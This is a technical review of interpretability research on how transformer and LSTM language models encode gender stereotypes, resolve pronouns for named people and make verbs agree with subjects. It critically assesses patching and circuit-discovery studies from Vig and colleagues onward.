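The term −ln y₀ is the model's preference for the stereotypical pronoun after the occupation, and ln y₁ is its preference for "he" after "man", which is correct English. For the nurse prompt, these terms are 1.97 and 2.57, so more than half of the effect is unrelated to the stereotype about nurses.

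A model without any stereotype would still have a high total effect. When Vig and colleagues checked their templates, the odds of "he" after "man" averaged 21.9, and the odds of "she" after "woman" averaged 17.2. With those odds, a model that gave both pronouns equal odds after every occupation would have total effects of 20.9 and 16.2. If these odds are typical of GPT-2 small, its mean total effect of 15 for one group of occupations is no evidence of a stereotype. Comparing it with the random network doesn't resolve the question, because that network has learned neither the stereotype nor the meaning of "man".

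Comparing occupations gives better evidence. The odds after "man" are the same whichever occupation it replaces, so differences in the total effect among those occupations come only from y₀. Vig and colleagues found correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 between the log of the total effect and crowd workers' ratings of how gendered each occupation is. By this measure, the models reproduce human stereotypes only moderately closely.

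Winobias avoids the problem with "man", since a model whose predictions didn't depend on the pronoun would score zero. But as Vig and colleagues mention, its effects could also arise because "he" makes "was caring" less likely whatever nouns came before.

### Are larger models more biased?

Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. The Winobias column supports this, apart from a slight dip at GPT-2 large. The occupation templates show no steady trend, since the effect falls from 131 to 97 over the first four sizes and then jumps to 225. A stronger link between "woman" and "she" could produce that 2.3-fold jump without any change in the stereotype. Even on Winobias, a larger model may score higher partly because it is better at connecting a pronoun with a noun.

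Masked models such as BERT further complicate the claim, because the effect on the occupation templates is smaller in the larger models. It falls from 3.7 in BERT-base to 1.8 in BERT-large, and from 29.6 in the smaller version of RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, to 1.8 in the larger one.

In *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022) measured occupational gender bias without relying on the words "man" or "woman". They gave masked models the sentence "[MASK] worked as a/an …", compared the scores of "he" and "she", and corrected for the model's general preference between the two. The average bias score increased with model size in both RoBERTa and T5.

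They also trained models to answer questions about Winogender sentences and counted a gender error whenever changing the pronoun changed the answer. Larger models made fewer gender errors, but their other errors fell faster, so gender errors made up a growing share in two of the three families. In DeBERTa, the third family, the share rose from 20% in the smallest version to 41% in the largest, where every gender error followed the stereotype. So whether the larger model is "more biased" depends on whether one looks at how many wrong answers it gives or what kind. These are all old models, and none of the results can safely be extended to current ones.

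### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

Vig and colleagues compared the indirect effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer. The effects were by far the strongest in the embedding layer and the first layer after it, then dropped, with a small rise in the middle layers. When they patched neurons together in order of their individual effects, about 4% of GPT-2 small's 9,984 neurons produced as large an effect as patching all of them. Of those, 57% came from the embedding layer and the first layer. Most of the remaining neurons added little, and many reduced the effect.

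The 4% result is less sparse than it sounds. Replacing the values of all 768 embedding neurons at "nurse" with their values for "man" reproduces the "man" run, because the two prompts differ only in that word. So 768 neurons, or 7.7%, must be enough in any model of this shape, whatever it has learned. The measured 4% is about half that.

The model's architecture also partly explains the concentration in early layers. Changing the embedding of "nurse" can affect everything the model computes afterwards, while a change at the same word in a late layer can reach the pronoun only through the few attention heads in the remaining layers. Lasri and colleagues found a similar pattern for number in BERT, where they could erase number information from a noun's representation in late layers without harming agreement.

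The evidence of sparsity is stronger for attention heads than for neurons. In GPT-2 small, patching ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them on Winobias, and the first six heads that the greedy method chose were in layers 4 and 5. Across the four smaller models, patching 6% to 8% of heads was enough to match the full effect on Winobias, and 4% to 5% was enough on Winogender. Models with random weights showed no such concentration.

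Three heads had the largest effects in GPT-2 small. Vig and colleagues label them by layer and head:

- Head 5-10 attends from the pronoun to the stereotypical noun, so from "she" to "nurse" and from "he" to "farmer".
- Head 5-8 attends to the words just after that noun.
- Head 4-6 attends to the other noun, the one that goes against the stereotype.

Earlier work by Vig linked head 5-10 to coreference from its attention patterns. It may therefore be a general-purpose head for finding what a pronoun refers to, using the stereotype only when the sentence gives no other clue. Head 4-6 is harder to interpret. If it just passed on the noun it attends to, switching its attention from the farmer to the nurse should make "was caring" more likely. The patch made it less likely, so the head may help to rule a noun out.

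The neuron patches acted at the occupation word, where the association begins, while the head patches acted at the pronoun, where the model attends to an earlier noun. The contrast between early neurons and middle-layer heads therefore doesn't mean that the model stores the stereotype in two places.

### How the effects combine

In all five sizes of GPT-2, patching all the neurons together has a much larger effect (97 to 225) than the sum of their separate effects (2.1 to 6.8). Vig and colleagues attribute this gap to synergy between neurons, but some of it could come from effects compounding on the odds scale. By a rough estimate, the separate effects in GPT-2 small, which sum to 4.0, would compound to at most e⁴ − 1 ≈ 54 for a typical prompt, about half of the observed 112. In GPT-2 large they would compound to about 7, far below the observed 97, while in the compressed model compounding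 could account for the whole gap. The evidence for real interaction between neurons is therefore good in some sizes and weak in others.

For the heads, the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%. Vig and colleagues infer that heads work mostly independently. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, found exceptions when they patched pairs of heads in layers 6, 8 and 9 of GPT-2 small on Winobias. Some pairs had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and others had a smaller one. They saw the same with pairs of feed-forward layers on the occupation templates. The sum over all 144 heads can still be close to the joint effect, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

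The third finding is that the total effect is roughly the sum of the direct and indirect effects. For the neurons this is true by definition, because no direct effect remains once every neuron at the occupation takes its new value. For the heads it is an empirical result, but the effects are so small that it was almost certain to hold. If indirect and direct effects of 0.15 and 0.09 combined by multiplication, the total would be 1.15 × 1.09 − 1 ≈ 0.25, close to their sum of 0.24. The size of each effect is more informative. In every GPT-2 model except the compressed one, patching all the attention weights had a larger effect than changing the pronoun while holding those weights fixed.

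### Other models, and "they"

The results for attention heads carried over to Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models from 2019. In masked models, the results depended on how the researcher estimated the probability of a phrase like "was caring". Because the phrase has two words, its probability can be estimated in several ways, depending on which words the researcher hides. In BERT-large, the effects looked concentrated in a few heads under one method and scattered under another.

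The neuron results generalized less well. None of the five additional models showed GPT-2's sharp drop in effect after the embedding layer. In most, the effect declined gradually, but in Transformer-XL it rose through the first third of the layers.

Vig and colleagues also replaced each occupation with "person" and measured the effect on "they". The total effects were only 7.5 to 12.5 in the four smaller GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 medium, the indirect effects were spread evenly over the layers, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model had no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference.

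*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) reports a different pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It identifies three sets of MLP neurons, which were more active on feminine, masculine or gender-neutral sentences respectively. All three sets were mainly in the first one to three layers, with a small rise in number near the end that was clearest for the neutral neurons in Llama 3.1. However, the sentences contained explicit cues such as pronouns and gendered job titles, so the early neurons may respond to those words and have little to do with stereotypes about occupations such as nursing.

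### Where the association begins in larger models

Prakash and Lee (2024), in *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, tested occupational gender stereotypes in LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each of which has 32 layers. They used 55 occupations and 15 templates like those of Vig and colleagues. They patched in activations from another occupation, using "nanny" for stereotypically male occupations and "wrestler" for stereotypically female ones. Neither word has a gender by definition, so this design largely avoids confusing stereotype with meaning. They counted how often a patch reversed the order of the logits for "he" and "she".

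Patching the feed-forward blocks of layers 1 to 5, at the last token of the occupation, reversed the order in 75% of the prompts for LLaMA-3-8B, 73% for Mistral-7B, and a smaller share for LLaMA-2-7B. Some of the failures occurred because the models split "entrepreneur" into three tokens and the patch replaced values at only one of them. Patching all three with values from "librarian" reversed the pronoun.

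To check whether the patch changed the gender the model associates with the occupation or the occupation itself, Prakash and Lee let each model continue 20 patched prompts. When the continuations contained pronouns, the pronouns switched gender in all cases for LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B and in 80% for LLaMA-2-7B. The text still clearly concerned the original occupation in only 40% of cases for LLaMA-3-8B, 55% for Mistral-7B and 75% for LLaMA-2-7B. These are low estimates, because they count unclear or nonsensical text as losing the occupation. Still, the early blocks seem to carry a good deal of information about the occupation besides its gender.

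Patching the same place also changed the predictions for a prompt that names no occupation. LLaMA-3-8B tends to complete "Washing the dishes is the duty of the" with words such as "wife". When Prakash and Lee replaced the output of the layer-1 feed-forward block at "dishes" with its output for "car", the top predictions became words such as "owner", "driver" and "man".

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) applied edge attribution patching to GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama-2. Their prompts put 320 occupations into sentences such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded". The altered prompt replaced the occupation with "broadcaster", for which the models' predictions were the most neutral. They measured the total probability of words for one gender among the ten most likely next tokens.

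In GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring edge ran from the embeddings to the first feed-forward block, and the second-highest led into an attention head in the first layer. This agrees well with Prakash and Lee's findings on early feed-forward blocks and with the early neurons that Vig and colleagues identified. The important edges clustered in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 small, which include the two layers with the strongest heads on Winobias, and in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31 of Llama-2. The Llama-2 list is only a rough guide, because Chandna and colleagues say that each layer they show holds more than 20% of the important edges, which can't be true of fourteen layers even if each edge counts for both layers it joins.

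### Carrying it to the pronoun

The larger models differ most from GPT-2 in how attention carries the association forward. Prakash and Lee ranked the heads by attribution patching and then patched the top 10 to 100, but this reversed no pronouns in any of the three models. Apart from the top head, heads in the same layer had similar scores, so they then patched whole attention layers. In the two LLaMA models, they had to patch 15 to 18 layers on average to reverse the pronoun in about 70% to 80% of the prompts. For Mistral-7B, they also had to patch layers up to 25.

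*Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) reports that the attention heads in Llama-7B whose removal most reduced gender bias were spread across all layers. One of them, head 7 in layer 18, produced a biased output that later heads strengthened.

Some large models do have specialised heads. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for heads that connect an occupation with its pronoun in texts where an earlier sentence had stated the pronoun. Switching off 11 heads cut accuracy from 0.80 to 0.16 in OLMo-2-7B, and switching off 29 cut it from 0.88 to 0.30 in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off 11 heads lowered it only from 1.00 to 0.96, so the spread over many heads may be peculiar to the Llama family. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) also found clusters of heads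 in Qwen2.5-7B, around layers 8 and 14 to 17, that attend more to stereotypical words. That study measured attention without changing it, so the clusters are only candidates for a role in the bias.

### Why some studies point to the last layers

*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that most studies place biased heads and neurons near the end of the model, although in some models the neurons appear at both ends. Chandna and colleagues found both patterns. In Llama-2, their highest-scoring edge by far ran from the last feed-forward block to the output, scoring 0.25 to 0.33 depending on the set of sentences. The top edges in GPT-2 large also ran from late components to the output.

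Prakash and Lee's results seem to contradict this. When they patched the feed-forward blocks from layer 21 upwards at the final token, the order of "he" and "she" stayed the same in 93% of prompts for LLaMA-3-8B, 97% for Mistral-7B and all prompts for LLaMA-2-7B. But a block can widen the gap between the two pronouns considerably without determining which one ranks higher, and Prakash and Lee propose that the late blocks amplify an order already in place. Reading the intermediate vectors as if they were the final ones already gave the biased order in more than 70% of prompts by layer 20 to 22.

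The last feed-forward block can also score high because it writes directly to the output for every kind of prediction. When Chandna and colleagues studied nationality stereotypes in GPT-2 small, the edge from this block to the output ranked first. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the block handles gender in particular.

Chandna and colleagues describe bias as highly localised, but their results support this only weakly. To reduce their measure of bias by 90%, they had to ablate the top 40% of edges in GPT-2 small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 large. If those percentages refer to all edges, 40% of GPT-2 small is about 13,000 connections. Removing that many could disrupt almost any prediction, which would also lower the probability of gendered words.

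The top edges for gender overlapped substantially between the "scolded" sentences and a second set about a miracle that "everyone praised". They barely overlapped with the top edges for nationality, which suggests that the method detects something more specific than general damage. However, further training on Shakespeare's text noticeably changed which edges ranked highest for the nationality prompts, even though it left the bias unchanged.

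## How does a model choose "he" or "she" for a person already named?

A first name narrows the choice between "he" and "she" more than an occupation does. After the prompt "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", GPT-2 small usually predicts "he", as it should. At a weekend hackathon in January 2023, Chris Mathwin, Guillaume Corlouer and colleagues looked for the circuit behind this prediction using ACDC, the automatic search that patches one edge at a time. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023), which introduced ACDC, applies it to the same dataset and describes the circuit in detail.

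The dataset had 100 prompts. The corrupted versions replaced the name with "That person", as in "That person is a really great friend, isn't", so nothing in the sentence indicated gender. The search treated each head's query, key and value separately, as well as the most important word positions, including the name, "is" and the two tokens of "isn't". ACDC deleted an edge if doing so raised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's predictions and the remaining circuit's by less than 0.05.

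### From "Dave" to "is" to "he"

The circuit has five main attention heads, each labelled by its layer and its position in that layer. Both numbers start at zero, so head 0.4 is the fifth head in the first layer.

The first step takes place at the name. Head 0.4 attends from "Dave" to "Dave" and adds a transformed copy of the name's vector to the residual stream there. The feed-forward block of layer 0 also reads the name's embedding and adds its output. Later blocks, mainly those in layers 3 and 5, process the result. Conmy and colleagues infer that these two blocks identify the gender.

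Next, heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend from "is" back to "Dave". The processed name affects both how strongly "is" attends to it (through the keys) and what the heads copy (through the values). Head 4.3 comes before the layer 5 block, so only head 6.0 can carry that block's output. This makes the gender available at "is", where the layer 7 feed-forward block receives more connections than any other node in the circuit.

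The layer-7 block processes what the two earlier heads brought to "is". Heads 9.7 and 10.9 then attend from the end of the prompt to "is" and copy the result. The feed-forward blocks in layers 10 and 11 have the largest direct effect on the output.

The model's use of "is" as an intermediate step is surprising because a head at the end of the prompt could attend to "Dave" directly. Conmy and colleagues regard it as early evidence of a summarisation motif, in which a model gathers information at an intermediate word before using it. They add that simpler tools such as saliency maps, which score how much each input word matters, could not have revealed the role of the layer-7 block.

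Mathwin and colleagues checked the circuit in two ways. First, they looked at the attention weights in an ordinary run and found that all five heads attended where the circuit required. Attention weights show which word a head reads from, but not whether it copies gender or something else about the name. Second, they used path patching on intermediate nodes, which gives stronger evidence because it changes the route through "is" and measures the effect on the output.

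Mathwin and colleagues called the circuit preliminary, with good reason. It reached about 65% of the full model's performance using 5% of the pairs of attention head and word position. Neel Nanda, who judged the hackathon, suspected that most words in the sentence don't matter for the task, which would make the 5% less impressive. Other thresholds gave different circuits, one of which outperformed the full model. The team also described the circuit only in broad outline and did not determine what algorithm its parts carry out.

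A name also differs from "That person" in more than gender, so the circuit may include components that recognise a name, or that prepare for "he" or "she" rather than "they". Nanda would have used a name of the opposite gender instead. ACDC can also miss components. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output, and ACDC found only one. GPT-2 small may therefore have backup heads for this task that ACDC missed.

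### How much of the feed-forward part is necessary?

Conmy and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks matter more for choosing a pronoun than for completing the "John and Mary" sentences. A likely reason is that attention heads can copy "Mary" from the prompt, whereas "he" is not in the prompt and the model has to derive it from the name.

A later search seems to point the other way. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, gave every block, head and neuron in GPT-2 a mask m between 0 and 1 and computed its output as

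h = m · h_clean + (1 − m) · h_corrupted

They trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions with as many masks as possible set to zero. On the pronoun task, they could replace nine of the twelve feed-forward blocks and 91% of the feed-forward neurons with their corrupted values, and the model still gave the right pronoun a higher probability than the wrong one in 98.4% of the prompts. On the "John and Mary" sentences, they could replace only six blocks.

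The corrupted prompts may explain the disagreement. Haider and colleagues describe corruptions that invert the gender. A block that only detects a name behaves much the same after "Dave" and "Sarah", so a search that inverts the gender can discard it, while a search that uses "That person" would keep it. The nine blocks also contribute to the overall prediction. This circuit's predictions diverged from the full model's by 0.337, compared with only 0.070 for a circuit found by an earlier method, Edge Pruning, which kept all twelve blocks.

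Edge Pruning trains similar masks for the connections between components. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) tested it on a larger version of the pronoun task, built from the 1,000 most popular names for boys and for girls in 2000. Their test set had 378 prompts. They say the original notebook used only five, but Conmy and colleagues report that the original dataset had 100. ACDC and edge attribution patching did almost as well as Edge Pruning on this task, but considerably worse on harder ones. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that cruder methods are good enough when the model chooses between only two answers.

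### Do later searches find the same heads?

Path patching has to test every head against every later one, which is slow in large models. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, proposed Accelerated Path Patching, which first discards heads that look unimportant. It scores the heads in two ways. One score uses the size of a head's weights and activations on the clean prompts. The other replaces the activations with the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts:

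score = |W| · ‖X_clean − X_corrupted‖

The method keeps the heads that do well on either score and runs path patching only on those. For the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, 48 of the 144 heads remained after the first stage and five after the second. Ordinary path patching, which Andersen and colleagues automated with fixed thresholds, also found five heads, four of which were the same.

| Model | Heads, path patching | Effect restored | Heads, accelerated | Effect restored | Path-patching heads recovered |
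|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5 | 75% | 5 | 75% | 80% |
| GPT-2 large | 73 | 74% | 23 | 80% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25 | 87% | 33 | 61% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 125 | 69% | 126 | 77% | 48% |

"Effect restored" is the share of the model's original logit difference that remains when every head outside the circuit takes its corrupted value.

Mathwin and colleagues' circuit also has five heads, but this is weak evidence that the heads are the same. The 80% is the overlap with Andersen and colleagues' own path-patching circuit. They found that this circuit shared four heads with a seven-head circuit identified by manual path patching.

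The number of heads found also depends heavily on the thresholds. Across 16 settings, path patching in GPT-2 small returned between 4 and 103 heads. A circuit of nine heads restored 97% of the effect, far more than the five in the table. The circuit of 103 heads restored only 79%, perhaps because some of the extra heads favor the wrong pronoun.

In the larger models, the two searches found quite different sets of heads. For Qwen2.5-7B, the sets were almost the same size but shared fewer than half their heads, and the accelerated search restored more of the effect. Evidently, several sets of heads can produce the right pronoun, so neither search identifies the only circuit.

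Andersen and colleagues left the feed-forward blocks out of their search, so these head counts don't include them. Even when a circuit has only five heads, all the feed-forward blocks keep running, and at the name's position, they process the real name. The results therefore show which heads are enough to move the gender to the end of the sentence when the blocks at that position can still compute it from the name.

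### Several cues for one person

Real text usually contains more than one cue to a person's gender. A biography may call Ron Masak "an American actor" and then "he" before the model has to predict "his". *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) used such passages from Wikipedia to test which cue BERT and GPT-2 rely on when predicting the last pronoun. Its test set had 1,435 passages, 287 for each number of cues from two to six, with the first name and surname counted as the first two cues.

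The study used the base-size versions of BERT and GPT-2, before and after further training on 2,525 similar passages. That training raised accuracy from 86.6% to 97.8% for BERT and from 66.7% to 77.9% for GPT-2. BERT has an advantage because it sees the words after the gap. The analysis covered only passages for which the model chose the right pronoun.

Their main method, value patching, is activation patching applied to the value vectors. For each passage they wrote a version with every cue reversed, so that "Ron" became "Amy", "actor" became "actress" and "he" became "she". They then patched one word's value vectors in one layer from this version into the original passage, and measured how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell.

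Patching the first cue had by far the largest effect in BERT, while later cues mattered more in GPT-2, except in passages with only two cues. In those passages, the first name had a larger effect on GPT-2 than the surname. This makes sense, because a surname doesn't indicate gender unless the model has memorised the person.

Amirzadeh and colleagues found the same order with a second method, in which they set each word's value vector to zero and measured how far the vector at the pronoun's position moved. To test whether BERT favours names rather than first positions, they replaced the first name with "he" or "she" and deleted the surname. The pattern stayed the same in both models.

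However, GPT-2's architecture may explain part of its result. Information in GPT-2 flows only forwards, so the vector at the last cue can already contain information from the earlier cues. The altered passage reverses those cues too, so patching the last cue also changes some of the information carried over from the name. The vector at the first cue can't contain information from later cues. In BERT, information flows in both directions, so the stronger effect of the first cue is harder to explain this way.

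In the circuit for "Dave", for example, the gender is available at "is" by layer 7 and later heads read it there, so patching the name in layer 9 might have little effect even though the name was the only source of the gender. The value-patching result is therefore good evidence that GPT-2 reads gender mainly from the position of a late cue, but weaker evidence that it does not use the name.

### Two people with different pronouns

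All the cues in a biography agree, so relying on the latest one does little harm. Relying on it becomes a problem when the text also mentions someone with a different pronoun. In *Robust Pronoun Use Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024), adding one sentence about such a person reduced models' accuracy by 34 percentage points on average, on a task that people find trivial.

Trinley and colleagues examined the internal causes in ten newer models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one of their texts, a technician is called "they" and a customer mentioned later is called "she", and the model must then give the technician's pronoun. Answering "they" suggests that the model linked the technician to the stated pronoun, "she" suggests that it repeated the latest pronoun, and "he" suggests that it followed the stereotype of technicians as men.

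To look for each mechanism, they trained a rotation of the residual stream so that a few of the rotated coordinates would carry the relevant information. They then replaced those coordinates with their values from another text and counted how often the model switched to the pronoun the mechanism predicted. In the six models they searched this way, the success rate at the best layer ranged from 60% to 100%, depending on the model and mechanism. The coordinates for the stated pronoun and for the stereotype had similar effects, while those for the latest pronoun behaved differently.

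They also tried to predict the models' probabilities for "he", "she" and "they" from all three mechanisms together. If g, r and s are the pronouns that the stated link, recency and the stereotype predict, the score of a pronoun a is

logit(a) = w_G · 1{a = g} + w_R[r] · 1{a = r} + w_S[s] · 1{a = s}

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the weights w are fitted to each model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions scored 0.915 to 0.995. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the three mechanisms account for almost all of the behaviour. But the stereotype term alone scored 0.870 to 0.991, so a high score is weak evidence that a model uses all three.

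The term for the stated pronoun added little, and in some models the fit was slightly better without it. This is hard to reconcile with their ablations, where switching off a few heads that connect an occupation with its pronoun sharply reduced accuracy in several models. They suggest that the stereotype uses the same heads, which would make the two mechanisms difficult to separate.

They found no comparably small group of heads that repeats the latest pronoun. In OLMo-2-1B, they had to switch off 72 heads to lower accuracy from 0.80 to 0.44, and switching off 72 random heads also lowered it by 0.22. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, switching off the single highest-ranked head of this kind raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90 on 50 test prompts. That head seems to have competed with the heads that retrieve the right person's pronoun.

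## Which neurons make a verb agree with its subject?

Researchers first looked for the units behind subject-verb agreement in LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before transformers. In one LSTM, they found two units that carry a subject's number over a distance. In GPT-2, many more neurons affect agreement, and the layers where they matter most depend on whether anything separates the subject from the verb. Finlayson and colleagues, who discovered this pattern, took it as evidence of two mechanisms, but much of the difference between the two cases may come from the way GPT-2 makes its predictions.

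### Two units in a recurrent network

An LSTM keeps a memory value for each of its units and updates it at every word. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM with 1,300 units in two layers. They set each unit to zero in turn and counted how often the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

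Only two units, when removed, consistently brought accuracy down to about chance on the hardest sentences. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Unit 988 mattered only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones. Removing either unit had little effect on accuracy for sentences like "the boy greets".

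The LSTM's update rule shows how a unit can hold a number over several words:

Cₜ = fₜ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ C̃ₜ

Here Cₜ is the unit's memory after word t, and C̃ₜ is the new value computed at that word. The forget gate fₜ and the input gate iₜ lie between 0 and 1. To remember a singular subject, the unit needs a high iₜ at "boy", then an fₜ near 1 and an iₜ near 0 until the verb. Both number units behaved roughly like this. A third unit, 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb, and its connections push the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. The network therefore preserves the subject's number until the verb, which a rule like "agree with the latest noun" would not do.

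Lakretz and colleagues identified ten other units that encode the number of the latest noun. Switching them off reduced agreement accuracy on the easy sentences more than switching off ten random units did. They concluded that the network has a distributed code for short distances and two specialised units for long ones.

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, found the same two units in the same network without switching any units off. They started from a number-neutral version of the noun, made by averaging its singular and plural embeddings, and used the chain rule of calculus to divide the noun's effect on the verb among all the paths through the network. One path consistently carried the most influence, and units 776 and 988 stood out within it.

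But in this analysis both units mattered for singular and plural subjects alike, and also when the verb directly followed the subject. Lu and colleagues suggest that zero may not be a neutral value for these units, which would distort the ablation results. The ablations were also judged by accuracy, whereas Lu and colleagues measured the difference between the two verbs' scores. The full model is right 100% of the time on "the boy greets", so losing one unit could shrink that difference considerably without lowering accuracy. The case for a separate short-distance mechanism is therefore weaker than the ablations alone suggest.

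Lu and colleagues also found that an attractor's number travels along the same kind of path as the subject's. When they fixed the attractor's path at its average values, accuracy on sentences with a prepositional phrase rose from 87% to 93%. Errors with attractors seem to arise because the attractor's number also influences the verb, rather than because the model loses the subject's number.

### Six sentence structures and seven models

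Finlayson and colleagues extended Lakretz and colleagues' templates to six structures and drew 300 prompts at random for each.

| Structure | Example | Between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The athlete confuses | nothing |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | nothing |
| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | one word |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | three words |
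| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | three words, including a noun |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | four words, including a noun and a verb |

In the second structure, the verb agrees with "lawyers", and the possible attractor, "friend", comes before the subject. When a sentence had a second noun, the researchers tested both the singular and plural forms of that noun. Their intervention, swap-number, changes the subject from singular to plural or the reverse, such as replacing "author" with "authors". They applied it to five sizes of GPT-2, from the compressed DistilGPT-2 to GPT-2 xl, and to Transformer-XL and XLNet.

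The total effects of 1,000 to 5,000 for adjacent subjects and verbs come from training, because networks with random weights had total effects near zero.

Adverbs made the total effect even larger, with the highest values in the two smallest models. Finlayson and colleagues suspected that an adverb signals that a verb is coming. They found that adding adverbs raised the probability of both verb forms, but raised the probability of the correct form more.

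Nouns between the subject and verb had the opposite effect. "Openly and deliberately" and "behind the cars" are both three words long, so distance alone can't explain the difference. Whether the intervening noun was singular or plural made little difference to the total effect in prepositional phrases, but in relative clauses the effect was larger when the noun was singular.

The researchers found no trend toward larger total effects in larger models. They had expected one because earlier work had found that larger models choose the right verb more often. But the total effect measures the margin by which a model is right, and a model can be right more often without that margin being wider.

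Transformer-XL had much smaller total effects than GPT-2. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that this is because Transformer-XL spreads its probability over more words. That can't be the whole explanation, because if both verb forms lost the same proportion of their probability, their ratio wouldn't change.

### Plural verbs as the default

Finlayson and colleagues also measured the margin, the odds of the correct verb form, separately for singular and plural subjects. In GPT-2 medium, the margin was larger for plural subjects in every sentence structure, whether the other noun (the attractor) was singular or plural. An attractor that matched the subject in number raised the margin, and one that didn't match lowered it.

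They suggest this is because GPT-2 treats the plural verb as a default. English marks only the third-person singular, as in "greets", while "greet" also serves as the infinitive and goes with "I", "you" and "we". Lakretz and colleagues give a similar reason for why their LSTM was more accurate with plural subjects when an attractor came between the subject and the verb.

A default toward the plural verb would not show up in the total effect. Suppose a model multiplies the odds of the plural verb by c whatever the subject is. Then y_sg, the odds of the wrong form after a singular subject, becomes c · y_sg, and y_pl, the odds of the wrong form after a plural subject, becomes y_pl / c. The total effect depends only on the product of the two, so c cancels. The plural margin, however, grows by a factor of c, and the singular margin shrinks by the same factor. A default could therefore explain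 the advantage for plural subjects, but so could a stronger signal from plural nouns.

When a plural noun preceded the subject, as in "The friends that the lawyer likes", the margin fell sharply if the subject was singular but rose above that of simple sentences if it was plural. No other sentences with a second noun had a higher margin than simple sentences.

### Two patterns across the layers

To find where these preferences arise, Finlayson and colleagues measured the natural indirect effect of each hidden-state neuron, then averaged the largest 5% of effects in each layer.

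In the two structures where the verb directly follows the subject, the effects rose steadily towards the top layer. In the other four, they peaked at layer 0 (the embeddings) and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Even a single adverb produced the second pattern. Leaving out "that" before a relative clause made no clear difference to either pattern.

The same two patterns appeared in every size of GPT-2 and in Transformer-XL. XLNet had only one, similar to GPT-2's pattern for subjects separated from their verbs. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms, one of which is active only when subject and verb are adjacent. They suggested that XLNet developed a single mechanism because its training presents the words of a sentence in many different orders.

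But part of the difference arises because GPT-2 predicts the verb from the last token of the prompt. In "The athlete", that token is the subject, so changing the subject's vector in the top layer changes the verb scores directly. In "The kids gently", the last token is "gently". No later attention head can carry a top-layer change at "kids" to that token, so the change must have zero effect on the verb scores, whatever the model has learned.

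This argument assumes that the experiment patched neurons at the subject, as Vig and colleagues patched them at the occupation word. The drop to zero supports that assumption, because patching top-layer neurons at "gently" would have affected the verb directly.

The same reasoning may explain why XLNet shows only one pattern. It predicts each word from a placeholder position that doesn't contain the preceding word, so it never predicts the verb directly from the subject's vector. Attention therefore has to carry the subject's number to another position even when the verb directly follows the subject, as in "The athlete confuses".

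In the control, an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, indirect effects were tiny, with a small peak at layer 0. This shows that training creates the effects, but it doesn't rule out that the architecture limits the layers in which they appear.

Architecture may not fully explain the difference between the two patterns, however. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, also found two patterns in other models and languages, including versions of BERT. BERT predicts at the position of the masked word, which is never the subject's position, so the difference between its two patterns needs another explanation.

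### One mechanism or two?

Mueller and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier study, were more cautious about what the patterns mean. They say they can't tell from their results whether agreement relies on two separate mechanisms or on a single one whose output the model uses differently depending on the sentence.

The researchers tested a simpler explanation for the adjacent pattern, that the neurons might just store common word pairs. They measured indirect effects for pairs such as "police officer" and "coaxial cable", then compared the 30 strongest neurons for these pairs with the 30 strongest for agreement. The two sets had almost no neurons in common in multilingual BERT or in XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word, so the adjacent pattern probably isn't a general effect of frequent pairs.

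It's also unclear which kind of sentence involves more neurons. Finlayson and colleagues found that the average effect among the top 5% of neurons peaked lower when something separated the subject from the verb, and suggested that fewer neurons encode grammatical number in those sentences. The lower average is poor evidence for this, since small effects spread over many neurons would also produce it.

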